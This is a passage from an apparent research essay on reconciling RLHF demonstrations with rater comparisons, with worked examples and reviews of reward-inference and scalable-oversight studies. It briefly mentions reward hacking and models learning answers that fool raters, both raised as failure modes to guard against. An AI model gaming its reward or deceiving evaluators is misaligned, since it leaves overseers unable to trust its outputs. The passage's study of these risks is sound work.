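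Estimating the coefficients from the same counts doesn't help. If the coefficients can take any positive value, the best fit treats one group as informative and the other as choosing at random. Whichever group of 100 is treated as random adds 100 ln 2 ≈ 69 to the negative log-likelihood. The informative group adds about 20 if it is the demonstrators and 56 if it is the raters. The fit therefore treats the demonstrators as the informative group on both prompts, because they agree with one another more. But a group can also agree because its members share a limitation, as on Prompt 1, where hardly any of the demonstrators could write the superb answer.

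Coefficients also handle a shared bias badly. On Prompt 2, the raters like polish, and a developer who knows this might lower their coefficient. If demonstrations are available, that gives the demonstrators more influence. But for many answers a developer has only comparisons, and then the estimate is

d = −(ln 3)/β.

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 changes d from −1.10 to −2.20, which is further from the truth. In the formula, a lower β means that raters choose more randomly, so the same 75% preference for the polished answer would imply that it is better by a wider margin. To correct the bias, the developer has to add a term for polish to the formula, like the bonus calculated earlier, and needs outside evidence of the term's size.

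Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that, given the true reward, each choice is independent of the others. If a hundred raters are all biased toward polished work, their errors are correlated, but the formula still treats their ratings as independent evidence.

### Answers the demonstrator could not write

The error on Prompt 1 is including the superb answer in the choice sets of demonstrators who could not have written it. Its absence from their demonstrations is not evidence against it.

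If the five demonstrators who wrote the superb answer were the only ones who could, their five demonstrations and the 100 comparisons give d = ln(25/80) ≈ −1.16. If there were 20 demonstrators and the only one who could write it did, d = ln(25/76) ≈ −1.11. Collecting more demonstrations from people who can't write the superb answer no longer changes the result.

A developer will seldom know exactly which demonstrators could have written a given answer, but may be able to estimate the proportion. If one demonstrator in fifteen can write the superb answer, and those who can prefer it 75% of the time, as the raters did, then 5% of all demonstrations will be superb. That matches the counts exactly, so a single reward could explain both the demonstrations and the ratings. The same calculation could make the raters' preference on Prompt 2 look consistent with the demonstrations, but only by falsely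 assuming that few demonstrators could write the polished wrong answer. Anyone able to write the plain answer could probably have written that one too. The developer therefore needs separate evidence of what the demonstrators can write.

Freedman and colleagues used grid-world simulations to estimate the loss when a learner is wrong about which options a person had. Reaching the goal earned 2 points. When the learner's assumed set contained all the person's options plus a better one that the person did not have, the average loss was 0.23. When the person also had options that the learner had left out, the average loss was 2.06, and the worst was nearly 25.

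In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. In one layout, every such route was long and crossed lava, while a route that stopped elsewhere would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed the person had considered this safer route and rejected it, so it learned a badly wrong reward.

Freedman and colleagues nevertheless suggest assuming a large set of options when in doubt. If the person could have chosen the best option, adding inferior options they didn't have does little harm on average and can even help, because it makes their choice look more deliberate. Leaving out options the person did have risks the largest losses. A developer should therefore remove an answer from a demonstrator's set only if there is good reason to think the demonstrator couldn't have written it. The researchers also propose having the robot check its assumptions with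 the person. For a language model, this could mean showing demonstrators the superb answer and asking whether they could have written it.

### Ranking demonstrations first

Some methods need no comparisons from raters because they treat every demonstration as better than the model's own answer. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, argue for this on the grounds that demonstration data "always enjoys higher quality and less noise", whereas comparisons are noisy and expensive to collect. One approach they analyse trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's answers. It then rewards the model for answers that the classifier takes for demonstrations. At its best, the classifier gives each answer a reward of

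ln(probability that a demonstrator writes it / probability that the model writes it).

This is positive for answers that the language model writes too rarely and negative for those it writes too often. Sun and van der Schaar warn that a simple reward model of this kind can fail through reward hacking, in which the language model earns a high score without giving good answers. Their "always" is also too strong, as the Reddit posters' summaries showed.

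*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) uses the language model itself instead of a separate classifier. The model answers the prompts in the demonstration data, and each demonstration is paired with the model's answer and labelled as the better of the two. Training on these pairs, with a loss similar to that of direct preference optimisation, produces a new model, and the process repeats with the new model's answers.

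In one of their examples, the question was how people in Southampton usually commute. The demonstration noted a lack of current data and gave buses as the traditional choice. The original model had invented exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking. After one round, the model described the options without figures.

Over several rounds of self-play, a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 63.2%, although it had already learned from the same demonstrations by ordinary imitation. Chen and colleagues report that this matched or beat direct preference optimisation with about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. With a related starting model, Li and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation did better, scoring 63.2% against 60.4% for self-play, so the advantage seems to depend on the set-up. Here too, OpenAI's models wrote the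 demonstrations, which were probably better than a 7-billion-parameter model's answers. Ranking demonstrations first should work when they are better.

Treating demonstrations as preferred to the model's own answers works less well once the model can do better than its demonstrators. Suppose a model trained on ratings gives Prompt 1 the superb answer 75% of the time. If its answers are paired with random demonstrations, 71.25% of pairs (0.95 × 0.75) will have a plain winner and a superb loser, and 1.25% (0.05 × 0.25) will have the reverse. These artificial comparisons favour the plain answer by 57 to 1, although real raters prefer the superb one by 3 to 1.

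Chen and colleagues also derive how far each round moves the model. In the two-answer case,

new d = old d + (ln 19 − old d)/λ,

where λ again controls how far the model may move. With λ = 2, each round halves the distance to the demonstrators. The model's share of plain answers goes from 25% to 72%, then 87%, then 92%. It settles at 95%, the demonstrators' own rate. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations "inherently imposes a ceiling" on this method.

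The joint objective contains a milder version of this rule. It also raises the reward of demonstrations relative to the model's current answers, but the comparisons can offset this increase. The table shows the plain answer's lead under each rule.

| Rule | 20 demonstrations | 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the counts | −0.55 | +0.41 |
| Ordinary RLHF, λ = 1 | +1.85 | +1.85 |
| Ordinary RLHF, λ = 0.1 | −8.04 | −8.04 |
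| Coefficient of 0.2 for demonstrations | −0.99 | −0.64 |
| Other answer out of reach for most demonstrators | −1.11 | −1.16 |
| Rank demonstrations first | +2.94 | +2.94 |

A negative number is right for Prompt 1 and wrong for Prompt 2, and a positive number is the reverse.

### Staying uncertain

A learner could instead treat the conflict as a sign that the reward is uncertain. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) take this approach in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said so to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to temptation. Inferring her reward from her words alone and from her actions alone will produce two confident answers, at least one of which is wrong.

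The standard way to combine evidence is to multiply the probabilities from each source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that this fails when one source rests on a false assumption, because every possible reward is then very unlikely under one source or the other. The two prompts show this problem. With 100 observations of each kind, the approximate 95% intervals are as follows.

| Evidence | Plain answer's lead | 95% interval |
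|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | +2.94 | 2.0 to 3.8 |
| Comparisons alone | −1.10 | −1.6 to −0.6 |
| Both multiplied together | +0.41 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

The combined interval is the narrowest of the three and doesn't overlap with either of the others, so the learner is most confident in a value inconsistent with both sources.

Averaging two rewards can also produce a choice that neither source supports. In another example from the paper, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours and $9 for one hour. Alice has asked for the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones, so one reward selects the one-hour flight and the other selects the nine-hour flight. Averaging them selects the five-hour flight, whereas an assistant that remained uncertain would ask her.

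To represent this uncertainty, the researchers propose Multitask Inverse Reward Design. It starts with two rewards, one from each source, and picks a random share b between 0 and 1. It simulates a set of behaviour in which a share b follows the first reward and the rest follows the second, then infers a single reward that would explain the whole set. Repeating this with different values of b gives a range of possible rewards. For the invented prompts, these rewards would produce the plain answer between 25% and 95% of the time.

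Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that following any reward in this range gives a true result at least as good as following the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee is modest, because if both sources favour the same bad behaviour, every reward in the range will too. A variant of the method allows each feature of a reward to be wrong separately, which covers more possibilities but gives the system less guidance.

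They tested these methods in a tiny simulated kitchen, where flour can be made into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. When one reward favoured cake and the other toast, the desired behaviour was to make dough, which is useful for both, and then stop. The two versions of their method were the least likely to let one reward override the other, although the agent sometimes did nothing. The researchers note that generating even one sample of the reward could take too much computation in realistic settings.

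A chatbot answering Prompt 1 has no equivalent of dough, because it must give one answer or the other. But before training, the developer can set aside the prompts on which demonstrators and raters clearly disagree and have someone check them, before a reward model extends either preference to thousands of similar prompts.

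## Which signal should decide a disagreement

Whoever checks a disputed prompt still has to decide what counts as the right answer. A developer could defer to the raters or the demonstrators, or treat both groups' behavior as evidence that can be outweighed.

### The case for the raters

On the invented Prompt 1, most raters recognised a superb answer that few demonstrators could write. A developer who always sided with the demonstrators would discard the raters' judgment. Raters may even recognise a superb answer that nobody on the team could have written. This point applies Leike's argument that evaluation is easier than generation to cases where demonstrations and ratings disagree.

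The main objection is that a rating may not record a considered judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When people in another dataset rated how harmful requests were, one gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. For pairs of requests that meant the same thing, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases.

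Defenders of ratings can reply that random errors cancel out over many raters. If 75% of raters favour an answer and a random fifth of all votes are flipped, the answer still gets 65% (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on comparisons with some of the labels swapped at random. Between one-sixth and one-third of the labels had to be swapped to halve the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers.

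The reply is weaker when errors cluster on hard cases, since swapping the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest nearly destroyed the signal. When Wu swapped half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, the reward model's scores still tended to rise with answer length.

### The case for the demonstrators

A demonstrator has to work out a whole answer and vouch for every sentence, while a rater only has to click on one. Wu also tested how firmly people hold to the choices they make this way. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. One person, shown the answer they had rejected on why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised it as "specific and accurate", although it contained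 factual errors.

The swap came after the choice, so the experiment does not show that the original choices were careless. Some participants who did not report the swap later described the trick, so they may have noticed it and said nothing. The experiment is still good evidence that a comparison commits people to little. Nobody ran the same test on people who had written an answer, so the evidence that writing commits people to more is only indirect.

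The model's answer is also less likely to sway demonstrators than raters, because demonstrators usually write without seeing it. Reinforcement learning can find answers that fool raters, but it cannot change existing demonstrations.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) develops a cautious version of this position. A penalty keeps the model close to an imitation of a trusted demonstrator, because the real person is not available during training. The researchers argue that the usual imitation is too permissive, because it rules out only what the demonstrator is known never to do. They propose a pessimistic imitation that enforces the stricter rule "Don't do anything I might never do". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic imitation restrains the model at least as strongly as the demonstrator's real behaviour would. The drawback is that the system must sometimes refuse to act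 and leave the matter to a person.

Such a rule would discourage the superb answer to Prompt 1 simply because few demonstrators write it. Its defenders can answer that missing a better answer often costs less than giving a wrong one. Let q be the chance that the raters are right in a dispute, G the gain from following them when they are, and L the loss when they are not. Following them pays if qG > (1 − q)L, which means

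q > L / (G + L).

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a better answer does good, the raters must be right more than 90% of the time for following them to do more good than harm. If the harm and the good are equal, anything above 50% is enough. Deferring to demonstrators is therefore easier to defend for medical advice than for birthday poems.

### The case for neither

Jeon and colleagues treat both demonstrations and comparisons as evidence about an intended reward. On this view, most demonstrators or most raters can be wrong, so a majority in either group does not settle a dispute. The developer should ask which group was in a position to know and, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend, stay uncertain until there is more evidence.

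The model has to answer somehow, and a system that waits for certainty is useless. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that people would be unhappy with a household robot that had to learn how they wanted their walls painted before it would bake a cake. The robot should bake the cake and pause before a step that would rule out options it might later need. Similarly, a developer can leave most disputes unresolved and investigate the ones where a wrong choice would do serious damage.

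Demonstrations and ratings can only be evidence if there is something for them to be evidence of. A drug dose has a correct figure, but a moral question may have no answer beyond what people think after reflection. Whether it makes sense to say that neither signal should decide therefore depends on the question, as does the raters' job.

### Coyne's three roles for raters

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs that raters can do. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may hold authority, as a kind of "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the designers because of whom the raters represent.

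| Role | Whom to select | How to check them | When to overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own answers | Whenever the designers disagree |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement among raters | When there is better evidence |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Not by agreement, since opinions really differ | When there is better evidence of opinion |
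| Authority | A random, representative group | Not by agreement or the designers' answers | Not merely because the designers disagree |

The roles also affect how to count votes. If raters split 60 to 40 on a fact, the majority's answer is a reasonable guess and the minority is probably mistaken. But if the aim is to measure public opinion, the split is the finding, and reducing it to a single verdict loses information.

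Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened contractors for agreement with them. In the same year, an Anthropic team let its contractors interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them for agreement. Coyne reads this approach as a search for evidence.

Combining extension with authority is incoherent because raters cannot represent the public independently if the designers dismiss those who disagree with them. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since a rater cannot aim for both what the designers think and what is true when the two differ. They are compatible if the designers want only to get the facts right, in which case the designers should select raters for knowledge. Evidence and authority can also be compatible, as with a jury, whose verdict carries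 weight partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how the court chose the jurors.

Unclear roles for raters cause practical problems. InstructGPT's contractors had instructions to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't specify by whose standards. Some raters may then follow company policy while others follow their own conscience, and the reward model learns a mixture of the two. A company may also advertise its raters as independent while privately correcting them, which makes it look less responsible for the results than it is.

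Coyne mainly advises splitting rating into separate dimensions and giving each its own raters, instructions and checks. Even "helpfulness" contains several dimensions, including correctness and verbosity. The standard behind each question suggests which role its raters should play. Questions of fact call for the evidence role, as do questions about community standards, such as what counts as offensive. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing independent settles the matter, designers can use the extension or authority role.

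This costs more and leaves open how to weight the dimensions when they conflict. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains hidden weights, and that the choice of weights can itself be decided by extension, evidence or authority. That is true, but it does not tell us what the weights should be, and the GPT-4o update suggests that much can depend on them.

### The same roles for demonstrators

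Coyne's argument is about people who judge outputs, so applying it to people who write them goes beyond what Coyne claims. Coyne does give this some support by noting that OpenAI scored applicants' sample answers when choosing contractors for InstructGPT. Demonstrators hired this way extend the designers' judgement, so the designers can rewrite any demonstration they dislike. But a pharmacist who writes model answers about medicines supplies evidence, and designers without that training should not alter the doses.

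Demonstrators have a weaker claim to authority. Developers usually choose them for their skill, but authority in Coyne's sense depends on random or representative selection. A single text also cannot express the views of a divided public, although texts by many randomly chosen writers might do so collectively. A representative group may find it easier to write the principles that answers should follow, as in the Collective Constitutional AI project that Coyne discusses.

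Demonstrators and raters sometimes disagree because their roles have them answering different questions. Suppose demonstrators follow company policy and write in a neutral tone, while raters recruited as a sample of the public prefer a warm one. Neither group has made a mistake. The company should follow the demonstrations if it intends to set the tone itself, or the ratings if it has promised the public a say.

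If both groups are extending the designers' judgement, the designers can read the two answers and say which one they meant. If both are supplying evidence, the developer needs to know which group was better informed about this prompt, and cannot learn that from reliability coefficients estimated from the same choices.

### A dose, a story and a moral question

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places rating tasks on a scale from observable facts, such as how often a name occurs in a document, to judgements that draw on a person's own beliefs. Disagreement about observable facts is mostly error that developers should remove, while disagreement about beliefs is mostly information, though always mixed with some carelessness. Forcing people to agree on matters of belief can produce absurd results. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence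 that achieved high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. Pharmacists write the correct figure with a long warning, and raters prefer a short answer with the wrong figure. Both groups are giving evidence about a fact, and a current drug reference outweighs them. Coyne treats dosage as a matter of evidence because designers have no special knowledge of it. Ordinary raters don't either, so the people who rate dosage should have medical training. General raters can still judge whether the warning is easy to follow. The developer can take the dose from the pharmacists and use the ratings to improve the wording.

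No outside standard settles which of two short stories is better. When trained writers and general readers disagree about the same excerpts, as they did in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a developer cannot call either group wrong without saying whom the stories are for. For an app that sells light fiction, a sample of its customers is the best evidence of what they enjoy, but a tool aimed at novelists would need votes from different people. The designers may also choose a house style and ask both groups to follow it. Coyne thinks companies are entitled to their own taste in style. But either group can be mistaken about questions closer to fact, such as whether a character's eyes change colour between chapters.

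Suppose a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal. Demonstrators write balanced surveys of the arguments, while most raters choose an answer that takes their side. Coyne would give a representative group authority over whether a model takes a stance on a political controversy. But an ordinary comparison between answers is a poor way to consult that group, because someone who supports legalisation may prefer the supportive answer without wanting a chatbot to campaign for it. Coyne suggests asking the group directly, for instance, whether the system should be able to produce this output. The group's vote doesn't settle factual claims within the answer, such as what a law says.

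Even removing inconsistent raters from the data is contentious. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent half of raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. If raters provide evidence, the developer could defend this as removing noise, although Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that it produces better reward models. But if raters have the authority to decide what counts as harmful, excluding some of them takes votes away from people who tend to be more permissive.

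### Finding the cause of a conflict

Where the two groups supply evidence, a few tests can help show which one went wrong. The table gives the result to expect from each test if the demonstrators lacked skill, as on Prompt 1, and if a surface cue swayed the raters, as on Prompt 2.

| Test | Demonstrators lacked the skill | A surface cue swayed the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Score a sample against ground truth | Raters' choices are usually right | Demonstrations are usually right |
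| Give raters more time | Their preference holds or grows | Their preference shrinks or reverses |
| Show demonstrators the disputed output | They prefer it but could not have written it | They find the fault in it |
| Show raters written critiques | Their preference holds | They notice the fault and switch |

Before trying any of these, the developer can ask the same raters again. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of these cases the content gave no basis for a stable preference. If raters cannot reproduce their own choices on a disputed prompt, there may be no real conflict to explain. But consistent answers do not show that a rater is right, or even that all raters are judging the same thing. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to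 mean emotionally supportive.

Researchers can estimate q, the chance that the raters are right, by scoring the raters' choices on disputed prompts against ground truth. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each of their tasks, which is enough to estimate a percentage to within about 6 points. The estimate applies only to similar prompts, because raters who do well on arithmetic with an answer key may do badly on legal advice without one.

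The hardest real tasks rarely come with an answer key. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* describes a way to test evaluators without one. Someone adds a subtle flaw to a real answer, so the altered version is known to be worse. Evaluators then see one of the two versions at random and try to find the flaw. A developer could use this test to compare raters with demonstrators, or hurried raters with unhurried ones. But it measures how well people find planted flaws, which may be easier to spot than natural ones or leave telltale traces. It also cannot measure whether people recognise an unusually good answer, which is what matters on Prompt 1.

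A developer can test whether raters prefer the polished answer because they are rushed by randomly giving some three minutes and others thirty. If the raters with more time show less of this preference, the hurried ones probably relied on surface cues. If the preference is just as strong, the polished answer may be better, or the raters may lack the knowledge to find its faults even with more time. With fiction, slow readers may also enjoy different things from fast ones, so a developer whose customers read quickly has no reason to favor the slower raters' judgments.

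Demonstrators who see the disputed output can say whether they prefer it and whether they could have written it. They should not judge their own work, since they have a reason to favour it.

Demonstrators act as raters in this test, so a persuasive wrong answer may persuade them too. Their explanations also deserve some suspicion, because people in Wu's experiment readily justified choices they had not made. Asking them to write an equally good answer to a similar prompt is a better check of their ability. If they could have written the disputed answer but chose not to, and still dislike it, the disagreement may come from a difference in taste, which this test cannot resolve.

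### Written critiques and other help

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether critiques written by a model help people find flaws. Contractors read summaries of one aspect of a longer text and listed every flaw they found. Half worked alone, and half also saw up to eight critiques from a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that another contractor had planted.

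| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that contractors found | 27% | 45% |
| Model-written summaries in which they found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Share of their criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |

Contractors found about 50% more flaws with help, and the share of valid criticisms barely fell, so they were not just accepting every complaint. The experiment also suggests that time alone is not enough, since contractors without help missed nearly three-quarters of the planted flaws even though they had no time limit and were told to be thorough.

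Even with help, people missed more than half of the flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could detect a poor summary but could not or did not identify the fault. The team had first tried helping people with comparisons but found that harder to work with, so the results show that critiques help people find flaws, but not that they improve choices between two answers.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested other kinds of help for people checking the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, a task with known answers. An AI fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time, and people without help were right 75.1%. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

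The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work on those 280 sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised people's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. Showing two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, did not help either. The best system used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help.

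Some of that two-point gain may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, people without help improved to 82.7% on the full set. The evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A developer who wants to learn what raters think should therefore give them evidence to check and leave out the assistant's verdict. Otherwise, a rater who switches sides may only be repeating the assistant's opinion.

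Critiques can also help people who are worse at the task than the model. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people solved exam problems less accurately than the AI systems did. On one set of mathematics problems, where the AI's answers were right 46.1% of the time, people who criticised those answers reached 53.1% accuracy. When people judged critiques of the answers instead, their accuracy rose to 56.3%. Many verdicts were still wrong, so a rater who keeps a preference after reading a critique may not have understood it.

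All of these results depend on knowing the right answer or where the flaw is. When someone changes sides on assisted dying after reading a critique, we can't check in the same way whether the critique corrected an oversight or drew attention to one consideration at the expense of others. Giving critiques of both answers, in random order, makes the influence more even, but it doesn't show which preference is the person's real one. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people often have no settled preference on such questions until someone asks.
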